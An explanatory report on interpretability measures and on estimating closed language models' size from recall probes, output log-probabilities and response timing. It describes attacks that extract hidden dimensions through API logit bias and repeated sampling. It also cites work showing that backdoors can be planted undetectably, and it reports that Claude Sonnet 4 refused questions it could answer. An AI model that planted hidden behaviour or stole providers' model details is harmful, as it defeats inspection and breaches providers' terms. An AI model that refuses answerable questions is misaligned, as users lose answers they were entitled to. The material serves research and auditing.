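Another way to describe structure is to ask how well a network divides into groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. A standard score for this, used for networks of all kinds, is

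Q = Σ over groups of [e/m − (k/2m)²]

where m is the total number of connections, e is the number inside a group, and k is the number of connection ends attached to its members. The squared term is the share that would fall inside the group by chance. Take six units in two triangles, joined by one extra connection. There are seven connections, three inside each triangle, and seven ends attached to each triangle. The score is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six units into a single group gives 0.

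An analyst can treat the size of each weight in a neural network as the strength of a connection. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) did this with a related score and found that trained networks usually divided into groups more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights in random positions. Training can therefore produce modules, but a clean division doesn't prove that each group has a recognisable job.

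The weights can also be misleading. If a unit sets negative results to zero, multiplying all its incoming weights by 10 and dividing all its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function the same but changes the connection strengths, and with them the score. Analysts can avoid this by rescaling all units in a standard way or by measuring how units affect each other on real text, though the result of the second method depends on the text they choose.

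### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests an objective test of whether researchers understand a network. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to write a short proof that it performs well.

The networks were one-layer transformers that learned to name the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. At the other extreme, a one-line proof can show only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

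An explanation of how the network works makes an intermediate proof possible. The network works mainly by attending to the largest number and copying it. A proof can check that attention favours the larger of any two numbers, whatever the last number in the list is, and then calculate how much the remaining numbers could interfere in the worst case. This takes on the order of 64³ (about 260,000) checks. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the proof uses worst-case bounds for anything it doesn't check in detail.

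An explanation therefore gets two scores, the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. Across 151 trained networks and 102 ways of constructing proofs, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Someone who misunderstands the network can still write a valid proof, but its bound will be loose for its length.

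The main obstacle to scaling is noise in the weights. Suppose a network's output includes 1,000 small errors of up to 0.01 each, with no pattern the analyst can describe. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically no more than about 0.3. The analyst can't assume this in a proof, so the bound has to allow for a sum of 10, which may be enough to change the answer. With many layers, the allowance at each layer feeds into the next, and the bound quickly becomes useless.

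Language models add another difficulty, because a proof needs an exact definition of a correct answer. That definition is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for a helpful reply.

### How hard it is to find a model circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses many versions of the search for circuits in simple feed-forward networks. Most versions are intractable in the worst case, and many of these remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

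Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes only one run of the full network and one of the reduced version. Finding the smallest circuit that works, even for that single input, is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient method can find it for every network.

Checking whether a proposed model circuit matches the network on all inputs is also hard. A network can represent any logical formula, outputting 1 if the input satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The empty model circuit, which always outputs 0, matches such a network only if no input satisfies the formula, and no known method can always determine this efficiently. Trying every combination of 100 on-or-off inputs would take about 10³⁰ runs. Finding the smallest model circuit that works for all inputs is probably harder still, because the analyst has to search through candidates that are each hard to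 check.

These results don't show that the networks people train are hard to analyse. Engineers routinely solve large NP-hard problems in scheduling and chip design because the cases that come up have helpful structure. The model circuits in sparse transformers suggest that training can produce such structure too.

Analysts can also accept a model circuit that isn't the smallest. Suppose they remove a network's million components one at a time in a fixed order. The full network does the task and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more component makes the network fail. They can find such a point in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit left just before that removal does the task and has at least one essential component, but it may also include many unnecessary ones.

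Worst-case results matter more if the developer has a reason to hide something. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain simple kinds of network can add hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. So an inspector who finds no suspicious model circuit can't conclude that none exists.

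### What two teams with the same weights would agree on

Two teams would agree exactly on the parameter count, and on a depth bound if they used the same rules. They should also agree on the result of a specified experiment, such as how much the loss rises on a given set of texts when a particular attention head outputs zero, but they might interpret that result differently. Removing a head that normally performs some function may have almost no effect if other heads can take over.

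Different groups measuring the same network would probably not agree on its learning coefficient. Two groups have measured how fast the volume of acceptable weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and both included the 31-million-parameter Pythia. Urdshals and colleagues got estimates in the hundreds for the Pythia family. The results of Scherlis and Belrose imply about 15 million, which is half the number of parameters, as in an ordinary model. The figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference could come from comparing predictions instead of loss, or from using the distribution of starting values, which limits how much flat directions count.

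Two teams measuring the same network would, at best, find only some of the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Teams that also chose different dictionary sizes and training texts would presumably have even less in common, although both might find the most prominent features.

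Measures that give a single number and measures that identify parts support each other to some extent. Ji and colleagues first identified a five-stage circuit for matching brackets in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia by intervening on its components. They then measured how sharply the model's predictions changed when they disturbed each component's weights. Between successive saved copies of the model, changes in this sensitivity tracked changes in the component's effect on the task, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about which components perform the task.

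For a small task in a sparse model, two teams would have a good chance of finding the same mechanism, because there are few connections and each team can test the other's explanation by deleting connections. For a frontier model, they could more realistically agree on specific claims, such as that removing a certain feature stops a certain behaviour on a published set of prompts. An inspector who wants a reproducible result should ask for such claims, along with the prompts, code and feature dictionary, rather than a feature count or a score for the whole network.

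## Estimating size from what a model remembers

Someone who can only query a model can't inspect its parts, but can test its recall of facts. A model can compute 17 × 24 by a general method, but it can't derive the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded. A model that reliably gives the correct year (1810) must have stored it, and storage takes parameters.

A founding year between 1500 and 2025 carries about 9 bits of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites two measurements of how much a parameter can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models store about 2 bits of fact per parameter, and Morris and colleagues found about 3.6. A model that stored a billion founding years would hold about 9 billion bits, so it would need about 2.5 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 4.5 billion at 2 bits each. It could have many more, since models also use parameters for grammar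 and reasoning, and some parameters may do nothing.

A tester can't ask a billion questions, and a test of 1,400 questions at 9 bits each covers only 12,600 bits. That much would fit in about 6,300 parameters, so the answers alone give no useful bound on the model's size. The tester has to treat the questions as a sample of everything the model knows, and use models of known size to learn how the score rises with size. The result is an effective size, the parameter count of the open-weight models that score like the tested one.

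### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a test of this kind, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One tier 1 question asks for the capital of Norway, and one in tier 7 asks which country the mountain Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Li took 557 questions from Wikidata and had GPT-5 write 401. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author.

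Six "landmark" models determine the tiers. Five are open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the sixth is Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question goes into the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, or into tier 7 if none does. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker landmark answered correctly and a stronger one didn't. The sorting still looks noisy. The date of Japan's Meiji Constitution is in tier 1 and the date of the Battle of Hastings is in tier 3, which implies that a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered the first question correctly and one with 7.6 billion got the second wrong.

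In the first version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half a point for naming a researcher's field without evidence. A model's accuracy A was the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.132 + 0.147 log₁₀ N

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points. The logarithm makes sense because larger models learn facts that appear less often in their training text, so each tier fills up at a different size. Tier 1 levelled off at about 70 billion parameters and tier 3 at about 1.2 trillion. Averaging several such curves gives something close to a straight line.

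To estimate a closed model's size, Li solved the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.132)/0.147)

GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 0.719. The exponent is 0.587/0.147 = 3.993, so N is about 9,800 billion, or 9.8 trillion. Li published 9.7 trillion, and rounding explains the difference.

| Accuracy | Exponent | Estimated parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.669 | 3.653 | 4.5 trillion |
| 0.719 | 3.993 | 9.8 trillion |
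| 0.769 | 4.333 | 21.5 trillion |

A change of 0.05 in accuracy therefore multiplies or divides the estimate by 2.2. On 1,400 questions, accuracy rises by 0.05 if the model correctly answers 70 questions it would otherwise have refused, or 35 it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

As a check, Li left out one open-weight model at a time and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and 88% of the predictions were within a factor of three. Some were much further off, with NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B estimated at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. Li's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 was 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, which got less attention than the point estimate of 9.7 trillion.

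### How the scoring changed the estimate

The two researchers who re-analysed Li's data found that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper said that these scores could be negative.

This matters because small models often guess on hard questions. Suppose a small model scores 1 and 0.5 in the first two tiers and −0.8 in each of the other five. Its average is −0.36, but a floor of zero on each tier's score raises the average to 0.21. A large model that knows more answers, or declines to answer when it doesn't know, gains much less from the floor. The floor therefore flattens the fitted line, and on a flatter line the same lead in accuracy corresponds to a larger lead in size.

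The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. In another case, newer surveys suggest that the highest peak in Bangladesh is not the mountain in the answer key. After they removed these questions and the floor, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They said this figure showed how much the method depends on such choices and was not a confident estimate of the true size.

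Their corrections can be compared with the original on models whose size is known.

| Model | True size | First version | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion |

The corrected figures are closer for three of these four models, but across all 89 the corrected line fits worse. Its R² (the share of the variation in scores that the line explains) is 0.815 instead of 0.917. So accuracy on known models doesn't clearly favour either version.

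Li accepted the criticism. He said he had produced the paper, code and data in about four days with AI agents, without any review, and should have reported a range instead of a single number. He also listed the estimates for GPT-5.5 under different scoring rules, fitted either to all 89 open-weight models or only to the 37 mixture-of-experts models. These estimates are for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning, so his original settings give 8.8 trillion here instead of 9.7 trillion.

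| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | All models | R² | MoE only | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None occur | 7.6 trillion | 0.908 | 10.4 trillion | 0.673 |
| 0.5 | Raised to zero | 8.3 trillion | 0.920 | 8.4 trillion | 0.777 |
| 0.5 | Kept | 3.1 trillion | 0.878 | 4.2 trillion | 0.826 |
| 1 | Raised to zero | 8.8 trillion | 0.917 | 7.8 trillion | 0.792 |
| 1 | Kept | 1.9 trillion | 0.784 | 2.6 trillion | 0.802 |

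The estimates run from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. The rule that best fits all the models gives 8.3 trillion, while the rule that best fits the mixture-of-experts models gives 4.2 trillion, so quality of fit alone doesn't determine which estimate to use. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

He later revised the paper. The new version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has no penalty for wrong answers, so tier scores can't be negative and the floor makes no difference. With a cleaned set of questions and 93 open-weight models, the line becomes

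A = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

and GPT-5.5 comes out at 4.7 trillion. The 90% band is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, or roughly 1.5 to 15 trillion, which includes the original estimate and just about reaches the re-analysis's. Li's argument for the new rule is that it leaves nothing for a reader to tune towards a preferred answer. That is a good reason to use it for comparisons, but it doesn't make the result more accurate. On the revised questions, the other scoring rules he reports put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.0 to 4.9 trillion.

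### Recall at a given size hasn't improved

One of Li's findings, that accuracy at a given size showed no clear trend with release date, held up in every check in the re-analysis. Li fitted accuracy to both size and release date for 96 open-weight models released between September 2023 and April 2026. At a given size, accuracy changed by −0.10 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to +0.08. The re-analysis repeated the fit with adjustments for developer and model family, without the landmark models, and with and without the floor, and the trend was always within 0.4 points a month of zero.

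General ability, by contrast, has improved among models of a given size. According to the "Densing Law", the number of parameters a model needs for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, Li finds that accuracy at a given size rises by about 2 points a month. If the Densing Law applied to rare facts, accuracy on them at a given size would have risen by 1.17 points a month.

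A scale based on rare facts should therefore stay usable for longer than one based on GPQA scores, which an outsider would need to recalibrate constantly. But over those 31 months, the interval for the trend allows anything from a 1.5-fold rise to a fivefold fall in the apparent size of a model with the same number of parameters. The result also comes entirely from open-weight models, and developers of closed models may have found better ways to store facts.

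### Next-word accuracy on famous texts

In May 2026, Nikolić used a different test, which shows a model a few consecutive words from a famous text and asks for the next word. The test draws on 37 texts that nearly every large training set contains, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. It needs no answer key or judge. Larger models get more of the words right.

The procedure has four steps:

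1. From each text, take 100 fragments at random positions for each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words.
2. Ask for the next word with five differently worded prompts, and count the answer as correct if any of the five gets it.
3. Do the same with four obscure texts, and record the accuracy on each famous text both as it is and minus the accuracy on the obscure ones. This gives 444 numbers per model.
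4. Combine the 444 numbers into a single index z, using the weighted sum that spreads the models out the most (principal component analysis).

Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts. For 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, Nikolić found that size in billions is approximately

41.18 × e^(0.62z)

with an R² of 0.95. When he left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore halves the estimate to get a lower bound.

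A second test compares two models directly. For each of 37 texts, it averages the difference in their accuracy. If neither model is really better at recalling these texts, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips the signs in many combinations and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If the first model is ahead on all 37 texts, only one combination in 137 billion has a total that large. Nikolić concludes that the first model is larger if fewer than 5% of the combinations reach the real total. Among the dense models, about 91% of these conclusions were correct.

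A closed model that beats a 405-billion-parameter dense model in this test gets a lower bound of 405 billion parameters. The final bound is the higher of the two methods' results, so a single wrong comparison with a large model can set it too high.

Mixture-of-experts models tend to recall these texts like smaller dense models, which leaves some margin between the bound and their true total size. Nikolić tested 16 of these models and reports that every bound was below the true total. The table shows five of them.

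| Model | Total parameters | Lower bound | Bound as share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 billion | 151 billion | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 billion | 405 billion | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 405 billion | 40% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 143 billion | 21% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 trillion | 111 billion | 11% |

Sixteen successes are encouraging but don't prove much. A method that failed on 17% of models would still have about a 5% chance of getting 16 right in a row, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as about 17%. Several of the 16 models also come from the same families, so they are less informative than 16 independent cases.

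The first row of the table is also doubtful, because the total of 176 billion parameters listed for WizardLM looks like 8 times 22 billion, which would count any shared attention blocks and embedding tables eight times. If the true total is below 151 billion, the bound fails for this model. One failure in 16 would raise the highest failure rate compatible with the results to about 26%.

Nikolić also checked whether different models had been trained on the texts about equally often. He ranked the texts by each model's accuracy and compared the rankings of all 56 models he tested. The average correlation was 0.91 for the famous texts and 0.43 for the obscure ones. This shows that models are more accurate on the same texts, but not that they were trained on them equally often. If one company repeated all 37 texts twice as often in training, its model's accuracy would rise, but the ranking of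 the texts could stay the same.

A company could exploit this by training a small model repeatedly on the 37 texts, which could make it look like a very large one. The texts total about 20 million characters, or 160 million bits uncompressed, and would fit in 80 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Nikolić assumes that companies aren't trying to fool the test, and so far they have had little reason to.

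### Two figures for Claude Opus 4.6

Both methods have been used to estimate the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated 5.3 trillion parameters, and Nikolić estimated at least 433 billion.

The figures are compatible because the second is a lower bound. Among the mixture-of-experts models of known size, Nikolić's bound was 11% to 86% of the true total. If the same range applied to Opus 4.6, the model would have 0.5 to 3.9 trillion parameters. Li's 90% interval was 1.8 to 15.6 trillion, so a model with 2 or 3 trillion parameters would fit both ranges.

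Part of the gap also comes from the test conditions. Li reported the higher of two scores for Opus 4.6, 68.0% with extended reasoning, while Nikolić switched reasoning off. Without reasoning, the model scored 63.1% on Li's questions, which gives about 2.5 trillion parameters by the same formula. Reasoning seems to help models retrieve stored facts, though it doesn't add any.

Their agreement is weak support for either method, since a minimum of 433 billion is compatible with almost any plausible size for a flagship model. The methods conflict for Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, because the top of Li's interval is below Nikolić's minimum. Sonnet 4 has an accuracy of 51.1% on Li's revised scoring. The revised formula converts that to 49 billion parameters, with an interval that reaches only about 160 billion, while Nikolić's minimum is 405 billion.

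### Why a model may seem smaller or larger than it is

Sonnet 4 probably scored low because it declined to answer questions it could have answered. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6% on the revised test, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion parameters, more than 20 times the estimate for Sonnet 4. Li found that Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. He therefore treats estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. Nikolić's task gives a model less reason to refuse, and one of his prompts tells it to guess if unsure.

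Penalising wrong answers raises the size estimate for models that decline to answer when unsure and lowers it for models that guess. When Li raised the penalty from 0 to 2, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1 fell from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. No penalty can separate the facts a model hasn't learned from those it declines to state. A tester could separate them better by requiring an answer to every question, then subtracting the number of correct answers expected from guessing.

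Training data can affect size estimates based on recall even more than refusals do. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would learn language but not facts about particular people and places. A 3-billion-parameter model of this kind answered 3.8% of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40.3% for the same design trained on ordinary text. An ordinary model with only 135 million parameters scored 12.5%, so judging size by recall would wrongly rank it as larger than the 3-billion-parameter model trained on anonymised text.

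No frontier company is known to train this way, but smaller differences in data matter too. In Li's three hardest tiers, 259 of the 600 questions are about computer scientists. A model trained heavily on technical papers and code documentation, perhaps to make it better at programming, would probably get a higher estimate than one trained on more fiction or news. Citation count and h-index together explain only about 35% of the variation in which of these computer scientists models recognise. Models recognise the creators of widely used tools much more often than citations predict, presumably because many web pages mention those people by name.

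Later training can change the size estimate without changing the parameter count. Li's first version overestimated the size of Llama 3.1 70B by a factor of about four, and that of Nemotron-70B, NVIDIA's modified version of the same model, by a factor of seven. It can also make a model look smaller. Nikolić warns that heavy specialisation, for example in code, can make a model forget literature. Deliberately removing books from a model's memory for copyright reasons would have the same effect.

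Distillation could make the estimate too high or too low. Learning from a larger model doesn't raise a small model's storage capacity, but ordinary training may leave much of that capacity unused. If the larger model's text repeats obscure facts more often than the web does, the small model may learn more of them and look larger than it is. It may look smaller if the text is mostly worked problems.

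Li suggests spotting such relationships by taking the hard questions that two models both get wrong and counting how often they give the same wrong answer. The share was 56% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which probably have the same weights, while the median for pairs from different companies was zero. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other companies' models 36–50% of the time, as one would expect if Baidu had trained it on other models' output. A tester who finds such an overlap can infer that the usual calibration may not apply, but not how much to correct the estimate.

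A hidden search tool would undermine both methods. Li argues that search probably played no part in his results, since no model answered more than about 28% of the tier 7 questions. Such low scores make it unlikely that the models searched for every question, but a service might search for only some. A tester could check for search by asking about events after the model's training ended, or by measuring whether obscure questions take longer to answer than easy ones.

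### Beyond the largest open models

The estimates for frontier models also rely on extrapolating beyond the calibration data. The largest model in Li's calibration is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the only others near that size are the Kimi models, at about 1 trillion. His revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model is itself an unreliable calibration point, because without extended reasoning it appears to be about a tenth of its actual size.

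Tier 6 adds to the problem because Li built it from questions that the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 got wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got right. In the first version, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1% on this tier and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 43%. The open-weight calibration models scored close to zero whatever their size, so their scores can't be used to estimate how many extra parameters a score of 43% requires. If GPT-5.5 had also scored 1% on tier 6, its estimate would have been 3.8 trillion parameters instead of 9.8 trillion, so more than half of the published figure depends on this tier.

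Nikolić's scale ends at a smaller size, since his largest dense models have 405 billion parameters, and his direct comparison can't produce a bound higher than that. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all have a bound of 405 billion, so the bounds can't be used to tell their sizes apart. The 433 billion figure for Opus 4.6 is half of a point estimate of 866 billion, and that estimate is more than twice the size of any model used for the fit.

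Larger open-weight models would help Li's method more than Nikolić's. Li's calibration would cover much of the gap below 4.7 trillion parameters if it included the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Detkov and colleagues tested. Nikolić calibrates only on dense models, but most of the largest open releases now use mixture-of-experts designs.

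## Estimating size from output probabilities, speed and price

Recall depends on a model's training data. Customers can also observe things that depend more directly on the model's design. The probabilities a model gives to tokens contain information about its hidden dimension, and the time and cost of producing a token depend on how many parameters the chips have to process.

### Why probabilities reveal the hidden dimension

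The last step of a transformer turns a list of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own d output parameters. The network multiplies each parameter by the matching number in the list and adds the products to get the token's score. A vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently.

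Take a model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. The output parameters are (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C, (2, −1) for D and (−1, 2) for E. Three prompts give these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden list | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 | 7 |

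The third row of scores is twice the first minus the second. Any other prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows, because any list of two numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Someone who saw only the scores could conclude that d is 2, because two rows are enough to produce all the others. The number of rows needed is called the rank of the table. In a real model, the rank rises with each new prompt until it reaches d.

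Services report log-probabilities instead of scores, but an analyst can still find the rank of 2 by subtracting token A's value from the other four in each row. This works because converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every score in a row (3.94 for the first prompt), so the differences between tokens stay the same.

Because computers round numbers, no row in a real table is an exact combination of others. Analysts therefore calculate the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies along each independent direction. The first d values are large and the rest are close to zero, so the number of values before the sharp drop gives the hidden dimension. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open-weight models. They measured the correct 8,192 for LLaMA 65B, and 2,047 for a Pythia model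 with 2,048 dimensions. For GPT-2 Small they measured 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The rank can also be too high. One number, the angle, is enough to describe a point on a circle, but the circle spans two dimensions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes the same effect in networks with a narrow nonlinear layer just before the output.

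A company could also inflate the rank on purpose. Carlini and colleagues describe how to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding random noise along extra output directions, too little to affect its predictions noticeably.

### The 2024 measurements

In early 2024, OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. But it also let customers encourage or block particular words by adding a bias to the score of any token. A customer could use a large bias to push an unlikely token into the top five, then subtract the bias to get the original value. With enough requests, the customer could recover a complete row of the table.

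Carlini and colleagues used this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it | Cost of extracting the whole last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

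OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. This confirmation is unusually strong evidence, since no developer has confirmed any recall-based estimates for closed models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently had the same idea and did publish a figure for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 rows for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th, an odd size for a hidden dimension. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, a power of two, and that about 500 corrupted rows had raised the rank. This explanation is plausible, but it means that 4,096 is an interpretation of the measurement.

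They then suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. They noted that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts. Even an exact hidden dimension leaves the total very uncertain. Among the open-weight models that Ellis and colleagues list, those with a hidden dimension of 2,048 have between 1.2 billion and 30.5 billion total parameters, a 25-fold range, but only 1.2 billion to 3.4 billion active parameters.

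OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response to Carlini and colleagues, to block the method or make it more expensive. If a service hides log-probabilities but still allows a bias, the method works but needs more requests. An analyst can adjust the bias until a token just becomes the model's top choice, which reveals its score relative to the others. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best version took 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were visible. Removing the bias as well seemed to block the method completely, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way around it.

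### Working with one log-probability

In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, a way around it. They assume that a service returns only the token the model picked and its log-probability, and does not accept a logit bias.

The model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so sending the same prompt again can reveal the log-probability of a different token. After many repeats, the analyst has values for many tokens, though not the same ones for every prompt. The rank calculation needs a table without gaps, so NightVision drops prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared at least once for every remaining prompt. At least d prompts and d tokens must remain.

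This takes an enormous number of requests. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, and the analyst uses 20,000 prompts for which all tokens are equally likely. The analyst would need about 870,000 requests per prompt before 4,096 tokens had each appeared at least once for every prompt. Dropping the worst prompts reduces this number, but the uneven probabilities of a real model increase it. Ellis and colleagues chose prompts for which the model's probabilities were spread over many possible next tokens, and made up to a million requests for each of 20,000 prompts. At about 40 tokens per request, the total is up to 800 billion tokens.

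NightVision's estimates of hidden dimension for 32 open-weight models were off by 23% on average, or 9% for mixture-of-experts models. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. Guessing 2,048 every time would have been exactly right for eleven models but off by about 41% on average. NightVision therefore extracts some information about hidden dimension, but much less than the 2024 method, which was off by at most one dimension on five of its six test models.

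The main problem is that the singular values now decline smoothly instead of dropping sharply, so a program has to find the bend in the curve. If the table is too small, the bend comes too early. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096, the program was still searching between 1,655 and 3,077 after the full 800 billion tokens. No model in the test had a hidden dimension above 4,096, which is half that of LLaMA 65B, a model from 2023. A frontier model would probably need an even larger table.

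Getting within 30% of the true value typically took about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method would need. At $4 per million tokens, that would cost $1.6 million. The roughly 10 billion requests would take nearly four months at 1,000 per second, and a provider would presumably notice them.

### From response time to depth

NightVision also uses the time between sending a prompt and receiving the first token. While processing a prompt, each layer compares every token with all earlier ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length, and each takes an amount of arithmetic proportional to the hidden dimension. For long prompts, the time is therefore roughly

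T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers and ℓ is the prompt's length in tokens. The constant β reflects the speed of the hardware and software, and α covers fixed delays. Ellis and colleagues fit α and β to models of known design, then solve for the number of layers in the unknown one.

Suppose a reference model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096 takes 2 seconds to process a long prompt, not counting fixed delays, and an unknown model takes 3 seconds on the same hardware. The unknown model has 48 layers if its hidden dimension is also 4,096, but 32 if its hidden dimension is 6,144.

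The measured time determines the product of the number of layers L and the hidden dimension d, which is the same in both cases. But the parameter count of a Llama-style model grows roughly as L times d², so the sizes differ, at about 11.5 billion parameters for the first case and 17.3 billion for the second (with Llama 3's vocabulary). If the estimate of d is a third too low, the estimate of L is 50% too high and the estimated size is about a third too low.

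Prompts have to be long for this to work. In short prompts, most of the time goes to other operations, and that time grows only in proportion to length. By Ellis and colleagues' rule of thumb, the comparisons start to take most of the time at about 16,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. Two IBM models that accept only 4,096 tokens produced some of the largest errors.

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and size were off by about 53% on average when Ellis and colleagues supplied the true hidden dimension. When they used the estimated hidden dimension instead, the average errors were about 40% for hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for size. Strangely, the depth estimates were more accurate with the estimated hidden dimension than with the true one. The two averages may cover different models, or some errors may have cancelled out. A size estimate that is 65% too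 high is 1.65 times the true value, while one that is 65% too low is about a third of it.

Another problem is that the formula for size assumes a dense model. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B has 48 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,048. With those exact values and the usual Llama ratios, the formula gives 3.2 billion parameters. That is close to the model's 3.4 billion active parameters but about a tenth of its total, because an outsider can't infer the number of experts from the timing or the rank. Ellis and colleagues used each model's own ratios where available, but an outsider wouldn't have these for a closed model.

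Ellis and colleagues also controlled the server. They timed each model on a single chip that handled one request at a time. A commercial service spreads large models over many chips, mixes requests from different customers and may make some requests wait. If the service used twice as many chips as the analyst assumed, the model could respond almost twice as fast and appear to have about half as many layers. Ellis and colleagues can correct for different hardware, and their average error stayed around 50% when they moved between two NVIDIA chips. But the correction requires several models running on the same platform as the target, and outsiders can't easily tell which of a company's models share hardware.

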